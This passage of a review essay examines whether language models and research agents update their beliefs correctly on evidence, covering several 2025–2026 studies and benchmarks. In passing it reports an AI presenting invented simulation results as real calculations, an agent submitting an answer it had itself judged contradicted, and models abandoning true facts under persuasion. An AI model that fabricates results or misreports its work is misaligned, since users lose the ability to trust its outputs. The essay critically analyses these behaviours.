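Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, but they don't think sycophancy is the whole explanation. Sycophancy would also lead models to give too much weight to advice that supported their answers, and it would not explain why they became more stubborn when they could see those answers. The study tested only models released before mid-2025, and it measured how they responded to advice, not to experimental results. A model might defer to an adviser who disagrees with it and still explain away a null result from an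 instrument.

### Comparing updates with a model's own probabilities

Researchers can also test for consistency without telling a model how reliable the evidence is. They use the model's own probabilities to calculate how much its beliefs should change. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measures this consistency with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient.

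In one of their examples, a passage about literature contains "I prefer reading social observers" and ends with "My favourite author is". The measure uses three sets of probabilities from separate runs of the model:

- The prior is the probability of each author's name without the sentence about social observers.
- The likelihood is the probability of the phrase "social observers" when the passage has already named the author.
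- The posterior is the probability of each name after the phrase.

For a pair of authors A and B, the two quantities to compare are

expected update = log [P(phrase | A) / P(phrase | B)]

observed update = log (odds of A to B after the phrase) − log (odds of A to B before it)

Bayes' rule makes these equal. The coefficient is the correlation between them over 6,460 combinations of names, phrases and introductory passages.

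The coefficient was positive for every model and mostly higher for larger ones. It was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters. Its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906. Models with higher coefficients also did better on four of six common benchmarks.

But a correlation does not show whether the updates are large enough. A model that always updated half as much as it should would still have a perfect coefficient of 1. Imran and colleagues also measured the slope of observed against expected updates, which should be 1. It was below 1 for every model, and only 0.48 for the large Qwen model. If that model's own probabilities implied that the odds should quadruple, the odds would typically only about double. The model also updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

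Imran and colleagues don't know why the updates were too small. They suspect it has something to do with the phrases being much less probable than the names. They tested only pretrained models, none much larger than the Qwen model, so the results provide little evidence about current chatbots. The probability a model assigns to an author's name in a sentence also may not measure a belief the model would act on.

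### Updates that shrink and updates that overshoot

Evidence usually arrives over many steps, and the errors can change along the way. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applies the coefficient to models that repeatedly play a simple game against the same opponent. In each round, both players choose A or B. The opponent is one of two types, which choose A with different probabilities, and the prompt gives those probabilities.

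Suppose one type of opponent chooses A 80% of the time and the other 40%. Each A then doubles the odds that the opponent is the first type, and each B cuts those odds to a third, whether in round 2 or round 15. The researchers compared these correct updates with the beliefs that models stated when asked, and with beliefs decoded from the models' internal states using simple classifiers trained to identify the opponent's type.

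Llama 3.1 70B's internal updates were about the right size in early rounds but too small later. By round 10, the coefficient for the models' internal beliefs had dropped below half its starting value. In a card game and a word game with hidden roles, it dropped that far by the third turn. Stated beliefs were less coherent than internal ones in early rounds, and their coherence also declined over time.

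Models may update weakly partly because they keep track of some rounds better than others. In Llama, the classifiers could decode the opponent's first and latest moves most easily and the middle moves least easily. The models also made poor use of the beliefs they had. In about 95% of games, they would have earned more by playing the best move given the belief decoded from them. The prompt allowed only a single letter as a reply, so these models could not write out any reasoning before they moved.

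In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found a similar tendency in poker. Llama 3.1 70B's beliefs about an opponent's hand were slightly closer to the probabilities based on the cards alone than to the probabilities that also accounted for the opponent's bets.

Other work has found that models can also give new data too much weight. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) examines reasoning models that choose a series of biochemical experiments. Background information in the prompt improved their results only a little. The models' stated beliefs, which matched their choices well, suggest that they trusted the data too much and ignored the background, rather than the other way around. The beliefs changed most after the first step, when new data largely replaced the prior, and later changes were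 closer to the right size.

That is the opposite of the popular complaint about AI scientists. It is also bad for science, because a model that discards its background knowledge after one noisy measurement will pursue results that are due to chance. The poker and biochemistry studies used different models and tasks, and together they give little support for any single rule about whether language models update too much or too little.

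### Near-perfect updates in an invented world

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) provides the best evidence that models can update properly. In its two tasks, models gather evidence step by step and state new probabilities after each result.

In one task, Twenty Questions, the model can ask any yes-or-no question and the hidden answer can be any animal, so there is no complete list of hypotheses. To calculate the ideal update, the researchers ask the same model how likely a yes or a no is for each animal. A model could be wrong about whether otters swim and still get a perfect score if its beliefs follow from its own assumptions.

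The other task, ProteinWorld, has a right answer that doesn't depend on the model. A program generates eight proteins, eight attributes and six experiments, with made-up names so that the model can't rely on facts from its training. The prompt gives the starting probability of each protein, the distribution of its attributes, and how each experiment's result depends on those attributes. The model has to work out which protein it has.

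In a smaller example, four proteins are equally likely at first, and an experiment measures an attribute called the Helix-Torsion Index at −1.47. That value is about 29 times as likely for the protein Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and almost impossible for the other two. Xylocorein's probability should therefore rise from 25% to 96.7%, and Nebulase's should fall to 3.3%. When Google's Gemma 4 31B answered without written reasoning, it gave 64.3% and 35.7%. It favoured the right protein but gave the evidence far too little weight. With reasoning turned on, it gave 96.7% and 3.3%.

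Filbry and colleagues measure the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum, over all hypotheses, of

p × log (p/q)

where p is the correct probability of a hypothesis and q is the model's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. For Gemma's answer without reasoning it is about 0.32. If Gemma had instead been certain of Xylocorein, the divergence would have been about the same, 0.31, even though Xylocorein was the right favourite. (The researchers replace a probability of zero with one in a million to keep the result finite.) They chose this measure because it heavily penalises a model for ruling out a hypothesis that is still possible.

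They also measured how the errors affected the final results by comparing the models with a program that chose its own questions or experiments and updated exactly by Bayes' rule. Without reasoning, all five models they tested ended up giving the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the program did, on average, in both tasks. On Twenty Questions, the weaker models' final success was close to zero.

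Reasoning closed most of the gap. Three of the five models had a reasoning mode. When they used it, their divergence on the simple version of ProteinWorld was close to zero, regardless of how many experiments they had run. Gemma 4 31B found the right protein as well as the ideal program did. On Twenty Questions, Gemma's beliefs stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic slips and calculations that ran out of space. After finding the right answer, the models also wasted thousands of tokens checking it. But they used Bayes' rule correctly without being told the steps, so they don't lack the concept, at least in this setting.

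Models were less consistent across separate conversations than within one. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. It also gave a higher probability that Russia would control at least 75% of the Donbass than that it would control at least 70%, which is impossible. Almost every model tested this way made such mistakes in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions came in the same chat, the error rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A research agent that starts a new conversation for each stage of a project could therefore begin a stage with different beliefs from those it had at the end of the previous one.

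### When the calculation is too hard

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on one another in complicated ways, and no exact formula gives the probability of a result. The standard solution is a Monte Carlo simulation. For each kind of protein, a program generates many random examples and averages the probability of the observed result over them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint. It could not run a program, but it reported made-up simulation results as if it had. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from average values and ruled out two proteins that were still quite possible. The table gives its answers after two experiments in one example.

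| Protein | Correct probability | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

The zeros are especially harmful because, under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the results of later experiments. The invented simulation was worse in another way because it presented a guess as a calculation, and a user who saw only the final percentages could not tell the difference. Gemma 4 31B, by contrast, recognised that it could not run code and used a numerical approximation instead.

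When the researchers let Gemini run Python, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein and matched the ideal program over the full set of tests. Gemini had already interpreted the problem correctly, but without Python it had no way to carry out the calculation.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that models may no longer need software to do their Bayesian bookkeeping, which a later section covers, because three reasoning models did about as well without it in Twenty Questions. ProteinWorld is a small test, with 40 runs in five invented worlds, and the most detailed comparisons come from single examples. Still, none of the models was among the strongest available by late 2026, so the results are unlikely to exaggerate what current systems can do with the same information.

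### When exact updating gives worse answers

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of having a model incorporate evidence into its beliefs. Some produced nearly exact Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. Chen and colleagues call the distance from the exact update the "information processing gap". Surprisingly, the updates with a gap often led to better results on the task.

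Bayes' rule guarantees an accurate answer only if the input probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model estimates that a symptom is ten times as likely with flu as with a cold, when it is really three times as likely. Starting from even odds, an exact update gives flu a probability of 91%, but the correct answer is 75%. A cruder update that changed the log odds by half as much would give 76%.

The sluggish updates that Imran and colleagues measured might therefore be useful in some settings, if a model's likelihoods are usually too extreme. They would do harm where the likelihoods are accurate, as in ProteinWorld. The two papers are compatible because ProteinWorld supplies correct likelihoods, whereas Chen and colleagues infer that the models' own picture of the world is wrong.

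Wrong starting beliefs can also look like bad updating. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that models often start with mistaken expectations about a biased coin but then broadly follow Bayes' rule as they see more flips. Most of their error came from the starting belief, which the evidence outweighed after enough flips.

When a model keeps a hypothesis that evidence contradicts, it may have miscalculated, or it may have calculated correctly from a wrong estimate, such as how often an instrument fails. Anyone trying to fix the problem should find out which, because better arithmetic will help only in the first case.

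### Giving up a sound answer

A model that changes its mind easily is no better at science if it does so for bad reasons. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five well-established facts, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They appealed to friendship and trust, or argued that a model can't really know anything because it has only learned from text, but they offered no evidence against the facts themselves.

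Each conversation included up to 20 such challenges, and the researchers ran each one five times for each model and fact. All eight models available in October 2025 gave in, typically within three to eight turns. After GPT-4o had agreed that the Earth is flat, it explained away the evidence, writing that ships recede into the distance instead of dipping below the horizon.

Eight successors from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were harder to persuade. Some rejected appeals to friendship that had worked on earlier models, and called them manipulative. The researchers still found an argument that worked on each model, usually one about whether a language model can know anything. The models tended to give in only when they had no reply left.

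By Bayes' rule, a general doubt about learning from text should not change a model's odds that the Earth is round rather than flat. The doubt applies equally to both claims, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A model can admit that it cannot answer this doubt and still believe that the Earth is round.

The test is deliberately strict. A model counted as giving in if it lapsed in even one of five runs, and suspending judgment counted as a lapse even if the model never endorsed the false claim. A model may also have been playing along, although the researchers excluded answers that made this explicit. They did not test people with the same conversations. The results show that persistent pressure can shift a model's position even on a well-supported statement, but the test does not measure how often this happens in normal use.

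A user's disagreement can also be evidence, for example when the user is an expert on the subject. *BASIL* (2025) separates reasonable changes of mind from mere agreement by using the model's own stated probabilities to calculate how far its belief should move. It then compares the result with the new probability the model states, and counts only the difference as an error. A drop from 80% to 60% may be correct after an expert objects, but probably not after a stranger objects without giving reasons.

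The order of the evidence can also change what a model believes when it should not. Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same product in any order, so a court that hears all the evidence should reach the same belief whichever side goes first. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with trial records from London's Old Bailey dating from 1674 to 1913. A model playing the court received the evidence in three rounds, either with the items most favourable to conviction first or in the reverse order.

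Models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved roughly as Bayes' rule predicts. Stronger evidence of guilt made conviction more likely, but the order of the evidence still had some effect. For trials whose pieces of evidence were approximately independent, the researchers also estimated the correct final belief. The large models' beliefs correlated moderately with these estimates, more than the small models' beliefs did. The estimates depend on another language model's ratings of the strength of each piece of evidence, though people who checked the ratings largely agreed with them.

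An order effect would mean that two assistants given the same data by a scientist could favour different hypotheses because one read the failed experiment first.

### What given likelihoods leave out

In ProteinWorld, the prompt states how likely every result is under every hypothesis, including the effect of noise, so a model can't blame a result on a faulty instrument unless the prompt describes one. The chemist with the suspect instrument had to estimate for herself how likely a fault was, and her conclusion depended on that estimate. A model in her position could do the arithmetic perfectly and still protect its hypothesis by raising the estimate after seeing the result, which a test that supplies the likelihoods cannot detect.

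In ProteinWorld, the true protein is also always on the list. In research, a failed prediction may mean that every hypothesis so far is wrong, and Bayes' rule has no step for inventing another. Twenty Questions comes closer to this situation. Filbry and colleagues let the model add new animals after each answer, although under strict Bayesian updating any animal missing from the first list would stay at zero probability. But thinking of another animal is much easier than thinking of a new mechanism for a disease.

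A model that draws conclusions well may still gather evidence poorly. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) reports that written reasoning makes models more like people in how they accumulate evidence and turn beliefs into choices, but that a gap persists in how they acquire information. The models in ProteinWorld chose from only six experiments, with the possible results of each described in advance.

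The researchers also ask the model for new probabilities after every result. An agent usually isn't asked for them during a long investigation, so it may carry on without updating after a failed experiment, even if it could update correctly when asked.

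## Where evidence is lost when agents run experiments

Researchers can study what an agent does with its results during a long investigation by reading its traces, or by putting it in an artificial world where they know the right answer and can calculate what each experiment shows. A large April 2026 study of traces found that agents often leave results unused. Work in an artificial world, from November 2026, suggests this is partly because agents often can't work out what their hypotheses predict, so they can't tell which hypothesis a result supports.

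### Turning a trace into a graph

Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents tasks in eight fields. In four, the agent mainly carries out a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. In three others, it has to test hypotheses to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identify the metal ions in a solution, or reconstruct a hidden network of resistors. The eighth, planning a chemical synthesis, falls in between.

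The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two simple scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold has the model write out its reasoning before each action, while the tool-calling scaffold only requires the action in a fixed format. The best agents scored nearly full marks on some procedural tasks with detailed guidance. On the hardest versions of the spectra and ion tasks, no combination of model and scaffold reached 60%.

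To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers turned traces into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and labelled passages as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments (interpretations of evidence), commitments or final answers. In a second pass, it drew arrows between the passages. An arrow can mean that a test addresses a hypothesis, that evidence informs a judgment, that evidence contradicts a hypothesis, or that one hypothesis replaces another. Claude had to support every label and arrow with a quotation from the trace.

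Suppose an agent suggests that a solution contains silver, adds chloride, sees no white precipitate and concludes that there is no silver. The graph runs from the hypothesis to the test, then to the evidence, and then to the judgment, which contradicts the hypothesis. If the agent instead sees no precipitate and goes straight on to a flame test, no arrow leads from the evidence. This is evidence non-uptake, in which an agent gathers a result and moves on without using it.

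The researchers then searched the graphs for good and bad patterns.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Evidence non-uptake | 68% |
| Untested claim (a hypothesis with no test) | 53% |
| Fixed belief (no hypothesis revised anywhere in the trace) | 71% |
| Revision after refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

In one example of non-uptake, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was looking for a molecule with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂. It retrieved a list of 20 candidates that included the right one, then tried structures of its own. The first, methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, has only 16 carbon atoms, so it can't have been on the list.

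In another trace, Claude proposed that a compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. Claude wrote that the compound therefore wasn't an isopropyl ester but submitted that structure anyway, reasoning that simulations can have errors. This is a poor ad hoc rescue because the six hydrogens follow from the structure itself, so errors in the simulation can't account for them.

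### What the rates count

These cases are clear failures, but the overall rates are harder to interpret. The rates cover only some of the 25,000 runs. The paper's appendix describes 626 annotated traces, while Science News gives the number as 619. A trace also counts towards the 68% if the agent ignored even one result. If agents ignored one result in ten at random, 69% of traces with 11 results would count.

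Some of those results may not have mattered. The instructions told Claude to label every tool output as evidence, even from routine operations such as copying a file. That may be why non-uptake was most common in the procedural fields, at 82%, and least common in the hypothesis-testing fields, at 60%.

The instructions also told Claude to leave out an arrow if it was uncertain. This helps avoid false connections, but non-uptake is the absence of a connection, so arrows left out by mistake raise the measured rate of non-uptake. Claude may also have missed connections between messages too far apart to fit in one window.

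Three experts checked the labels and arrows in 25 traces and agreed with Claude on 95.7% of them and with one another on 92.6%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was only 0.07, because the experts marked almost everything as correct and would often have agreed by chance. The researchers therefore also report an adjusted measure, which doubles the rate of agreement and subtracts one, giving about 0.85. The check shows that Claude made few wrong labels and arrows, but it is weaker evidence about whether Claude left arrows out.

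Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models under study, so it may have judged its own traces differently. The breakdown by model shows no obvious favouritism.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence non-uptake | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Fixed belief | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

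Claude performed best on the tasks but had the highest rate of non-uptake. It also made the most tool calls, which gave it more chances to leave a result unused. A high rate of non-uptake is therefore not a reliable sign of a weak agent.

One passage in the appendix conflicts with this breakdown. In it, non-uptake is 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o, and revision after refutation is 4% and 1%, respectively. The table's figures fit the overall rates much better, so the passage may describe an earlier version of the analysis.

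A bigger problem for the popular claim is that the rates cover all annotated traces, including those in which no evidence contradicted the agent's hypothesis. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, but its trace still counts toward the 71% with fixed beliefs. How agents respond when a result contradicts their hypothesis matters more.

Claude revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 41% of its traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. It therefore revised in at least 64% of the traces that contained either pattern, and the share would be higher if some traces contained both. For GPT-4o, the share is at least 47%. These rough estimates probably leave out contradictions that the agents never noticed, because the annotator needed a supporting quotation. Still, they are inconsistent with an AI that simply refuses to change its hypothesis.

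The models are also dated, with GPT-4o from 2024 and the other two from 2025. Science News reported that the benchmark had not yet been tried with reasoning models, although GPT-OSS-120B writes reasoning steps before it answers. That model produced malformed output in 41% of its traces, such as tool calls that the software couldn't read, so its rates partly reflect formatting errors.

### Better models or better scaffolds

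Ríos-García and colleagues also asked how much an agent's success depends on the model and how much on the scaffold. They first tested each model on questions about each field, some requiring knowledge and others reasoning, and used a standard formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly.

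They then fitted a statistical model that predicted success on the full tasks from these abilities and other factors. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, the field and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The researchers conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot repair the failures they observed. Bisht and colleagues, whose team includes two of the same researchers, cite the result to support a similar argument that a scaffold's critics and ranking steps only choose among ideas the model has already produced.

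The figures don't support such a broad conclusion. A factor's share of the variation depends on how much that factor varied in the experiment. The two scaffolds were much alike, so they would explain little of the variation even if a better scaffold could improve results. The paper acknowledges that its scores apply to minimal scaffolds and that it did not test planners, long-term memory or teams of agents. It also tested only three language models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of reasoning ability from the effects of other differences between them.

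The analysis also covers task success, not the use of evidence. Ríos-García and colleagues write that the poor reasoning patterns persist across scaffolds, but they built their graphs only from ReAct traces, which contain written reasoning.

In a further experiment, the researchers started agents partway through earlier runs. They chose tasks that agents sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and put the opening steps of an old run into each new conversation as if the agent had just taken them. The software repeated the tool calls from those steps so that the simulated laboratory was in the matching state.

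When agents had to train a program to predict material properties, giving them just one or two steps from a successful run raised their success rate. In the spectra, ion and synthesis tasks, agents improved only when they received all but the last one or two steps, by which point most of the work was done. Giving agents late steps from a failed run lowered their success rate to 12% or less in the spectra and ion tasks.

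Ríos-García and colleagues take this last result as a sign that mistaken reasoning anchors an agent. That would fit the experiments in which Gemma was less willing to change an answer presented as its own. But in the ion task, a failed run also uses up some of a limited sample, and repeating its tool calls would use up the same amount, so the agent may have inherited a depleted sample as well as mistaken reasoning.

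The abstract states that the reasoning failures persist even when agents receive nearly complete successful runs. But the reported outcomes of this experiment are success rates, which rose sharply in that condition. They don't show whether agents used evidence better or just finished work that was almost complete.

### Repairing a system without finding the fault

To find out why agents fail to use a result, researchers need to know what the result implies. *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial world that makes this possible. Each system is a simulated organism whose 20 genes raise or lower one another's activity. Three external signals also act on some of the genes. The agent can't see these connections, only three readings, such as a "stress index". All the names are invented, so the agent can't rely on facts from biology.

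The program repeatedly updates the activity of each gene until the system settles:

new activity of gene i = S(β × (inputs from other genes + external signals + bias)) + noise

The function S turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how steeply it rises. Because S is curved, the effect of changing two genes together usually differs from the sum of their separate effects.

In the diagnostic version of the task, one gene is stuck at high or low activity, or one signal is always on, and at least one reading is outside its healthy range. The agent can run up to 31 experiments, in which it can block, boost or partly suppress genes and switch on signals. It then names the fault and cannot change its answer. It can test a repair only after that, so it cannot find one by trial and error and work backwards to a diagnosis.

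*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, analyses 420 sessions of this task, in which seven models each worked on the same 60 systems. The table gives average scores on the 20 systems of medium difficulty.

| Model | Repair | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 90% | 20% |
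| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 7.5% |

Every model repaired systems more often than it diagnosed them, although the difference for GPT-4o was too small to be meaningful. Repair also needs little understanding. A simple program that blocks each gene once and adds up the effects scored 70% on repair, higher than three of the language models did, but 10% on diagnosis.

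For example, suppose gene A switches on gene B, which raises a stress reading, and the reading is too high because one of the two genes is stuck on. Blocking B lowers the reading whichever gene is at fault, so it is a good repair, but the agent learns nothing about the cause. Blocking A lowers the reading only if A is stuck, so it is a discriminating experiment that shows which gene is at fault.

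This happened to Opus 4.6 even on one of the easy systems. It blocked genes in groups of five to narrow down the fault, then tested single genes. After 21 experiments it concluded that gene G012 was stuck high. Blocking G012 brought every reading back into its healthy range, but the real fault was that G018 was stuck low.

The exact scores may change. Gogleva and colleagues say in a November 2026 note that later software fixes affect some results and comparisons. A reviewer had also found that the original scoring program gave agents credit for readings that were never abnormal, and the repair scores above are corrected for this.

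### Evidence that does not reach the diagnosis

Too few experiments may not explain the agents' wrong diagnoses. Models that explored more tended to diagnose better, but within each model, sessions with more experiments than usual succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 29% for sessions with fewer.

Some faults might also have been impossible to identify, so Gogleva and colleagues simulated every possible fault and every available intervention. The cause was identifiable in 53 of the 60 systems. In 14 of these, only the true fault matched the initial readings, and in the other 39, experiments could rule out the other faults that matched. In the remaining seven systems, at least one other fault would have given the same results as the true one in every available experiment.

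The agents chose experiments only slightly better than chance. An experiment counted as discriminating if at least one reading would differ by more than 0.10 between the true fault and another fault that matched at the start. Agents chose such experiments 24.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% for random choices. This is a demanding comparison because the agents didn't know the true fault or the connections.

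Even so, in 91% of the relevant sessions the agent ran at least one discriminating experiment before naming a fault. It made the right diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions. The agent usually had plenty of time to use the evidence, since it ran a median of 16 more experiments after the first discriminating one.

The 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent that picks 15 experiments at random will almost always include a discriminating one if a fifth of those available are discriminating. Also, in 15 of the 39 systems where experiments could settle the diagnosis, no single experiment ruled out every alternative, so some agents in the 91% had useful evidence but not enough for a diagnosis.

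The systems where only one fault matched the initial readings provide a cleaner test, because agents had no other faults to rule out. Agents still succeeded only 31% of the time, which can't be explained by a lack of experiments that distinguish between faults. However, to recognise that only one fault fits, an agent has to know what readings each fault would produce.

In one session, an agent passed over evidence against its eventual answer. It suspected gene G008 and tested it by blocking, boosting and partly suppressing it. In each test, one of the readings was closer to the value expected from the true fault than to the value expected from a fault in G008. After 14 more experiments, the agent still named G008. Its repair then worked, so it received no sign that its answer was wrong.

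The appendix makes this case less damning than the main text suggests. None of the agent's single-gene experiments before the diagnosis met the researchers' own standard for telling the two faults apart. The results favoured the true fault but were not conclusive. Weak evidence can add up. If three independent results were each twice as probable under the true fault as under the other, they would multiply its odds by eight. But the agent had no list of predictions to compare with its results. It ran the decisive experiment just after it had named G008, when it could no longer change its answer. A fault in G008 would have given a reading of 0.79, but the agent observed 0.60.

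The results were even more lopsided for faults in the external signals. A signal that is always on can look like a gene that is stuck on. An agent can tell them apart by switching on the suspected signal, which has no further effect if it is already on. In 36 of the 56 sessions with such a fault, the agent ran this experiment before its diagnosis. Only one of the 56 sessions earned any credit for diagnosis, half credit for naming the right signal with the wrong kind of fault. An agent can easily dismiss a result of "no change" if it hasn't worked out that one of its hypotheses predicts it.

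### Finding the step that fails

Gogleva and colleagues then looked for the step at which the reasoning fails. They gave the models records of real sessions, with different amounts of help, and compared the answers. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

| Probe | What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One decisive result, two possible faults, and the reading each fault predicts | 97–100% |
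| 2 | The same, plus an assigned hypothesis that the result contradicts | 94–100% |
| 2 | The same, plus an assigned hypothesis that the result supports | 74–100% |
| 3a | A full record of experiments, two possible faults, and the readings each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| 3b | The full record and the two possible faults, without predictions | 51–74% |
| 3c | The full record only | 37–77% |

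Probe 1 shows that the models could interpret a decisive result. In Probe 2, they had to decide whether to keep an assigned hypothesis, and they almost always dropped it when the result contradicted it. DeepSeek V3 had more trouble keeping a hypothesis that the result supported.

In Probe 3a, the models did well even though the decisive result was buried in a record with a median of 22 experiments, so they could find it. In Probe 3b, the researchers kept the same record and two faults but removed the predictions and a sentence about the size of the noise. Every model did much worse. DeepSeek V3 scored 51% and Qwen 3.5 scored 53%, where random guessing would score 50%, so these two models got almost nothing from the evidence.

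Most of the records came from Opus 4.6. In a repeat of Probes 3a and 3b with records from Qwen 3.5, accuracy was 84–95% with predictions and 37–72% without them, so the drop was not specific to how Opus investigates.

These results suggest that the models fail to work out predictions, rather than refuse to revise their hypotheses. To compare two faults, a model has to infer from earlier experiments how the genes affect one another, then calculate how each fault would change the readings in a later experiment. The medium-difficulty systems have 58 to 75 connections, some of which form loops. When the researchers did this calculation for the models, the models drew the right conclusion. The same contrast appears in ProteinWorld, where reasoning models made almost exactly the correct updates when the prompt stated how likely each result was.

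Probe 2 alone can't rule out stubbornness, because the researchers assigned the hypothesis. A model may be less likely to drop a hypothesis it proposed itself, as Gemma was with its own answers. Opus 4.6 provides better evidence. It diagnosed 58% of these 43 systems during its own sessions, and again scored 58% when it later read nearly the same evidence as a neutral record, with no earlier hypothesis. If attachment to its own ideas had been the main problem, it should have scored higher on the neutral record. With 43 systems, though, the comparison could miss a moderate effect.

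The weaker models did benefit from the records of someone else's investigation. GPT-4o went from 9% in its own sessions to 37% with those records, and GPT-5.1 went from 12% to 42%. Some of their failures arose at an earlier stage, because they gathered poorer evidence or lost track during a long session.

The missing predictions may not explain all of the drop in Probe 3b. Qwen 3.5 chose correctly between two faults in only 53% of cases in that probe, but it named the exact fault in 77% of cases in Probe 3c, where choosing among several dozen possibilities should have been harder. Qwen may have used a shortcut that works for an open question, or the wording of the two-way question may have caused errors.

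There is also no human score for comparison. *CausalSweep*, a program given the correct update formula but not the connections, diagnosed only 10% of the medium-difficulty systems. Most scientists might also find the calculation that models fail to do hard without a computer.

### Results that show nothing

The models were much worse at recognising a result that favours neither fault. Suppose one fault would produce a reading of 0.50 and the other 0.52, and the observed reading is 0.53. The prompt says that noise commonly shifts readings by up to 0.05, so the result fits both.

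On 43 results of this kind, models gave the correct answer, "undetermined", only 30–53% of the time. They usually chose the fault whose prediction was numerically closer. When assigned a hypothesis, models switched to the other one in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases, although nothing in the result justified the change.

The seven models again avoided answering "undetermined" when they had the full records in Probe 3b. They gave that answer only once in 301 responses, even though two of them did barely better than chance. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading would reward this habit, but the experiment doesn't show where it came from.

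An agent that treats noise as evidence can abandon a good hypothesis or gain confidence in a bad one. Annotators who check only whether a trace shows the agent using evidence and revising its beliefs would record this as good scientific practice.

### Testing a cause in both directions

Agents that had both raised and lowered the true cause before making a diagnosis were right 71% of the time, compared with 4% for agents that had changed it in only one direction. No agent correctly named a cause that it had never tested. The pattern held for every model, though some of the groups were small.

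Testing in both directions might help because the contrast between the two results is easier to interpret than either result alone. For example, if a gene is stuck at its maximum, boosting it should change little, while blocking it should have a large effect. Biologists use the same approach when they compare the effects of suppressing and activating a gene.

But the extra test may be a result of good reasoning rather than its cause, because an agent that already suspects the right gene is likely to test it more thoroughly. Testing a gene in both directions also isn't enough to prevent errors. In the G008 case, the agent did this with the wrong gene and still blamed it.

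Differences between models also don't show whether testing in both directions helps agents diagnose systems. DeepSeek V3 had the highest overall rate of testing in both directions, 43%, but diagnosed only 22% of the 60 systems. Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, 20%, and diagnosed 53%. To find out, researchers would have to assign some agents to test every suspect in both directions and compare them with agents that choose their own tests.

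### How the two studies fit together

Ríos-García and colleagues measured whether an agent's text uses a result, while Gogleva and colleagues measured whether the agent reached the conclusion that its results supported. A result may go unused in a trace because it was irrelevant, because the agent overlooked it, or because the agent read it but could not work out which hypothesis it favoured. The experiments in LUCA show that this last failure is common in at least one setting.

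Missing predictions may be less common in chemistry. Agents in LUCA had to discover how each system worked before they could predict anything, whereas a model trained on chemistry textbooks already has information about how silver reacts with chloride. Missing predictions also don't explain every failure. Claude used its own simulation to predict the spectrum of its proposed isopropyl ester, compared the prediction with the measured spectrum, stated that the two disagreed, and kept the hypothesis.

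*Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), which analyses agents' trajectories on inquiry tasks, suggests that a model's first hypothesis may also influence how it interprets later results, so that it fits new data to the hypothesis instead of using the data to test it. This would be hard to detect by counting unused results, because the agent would appear to be using its evidence.

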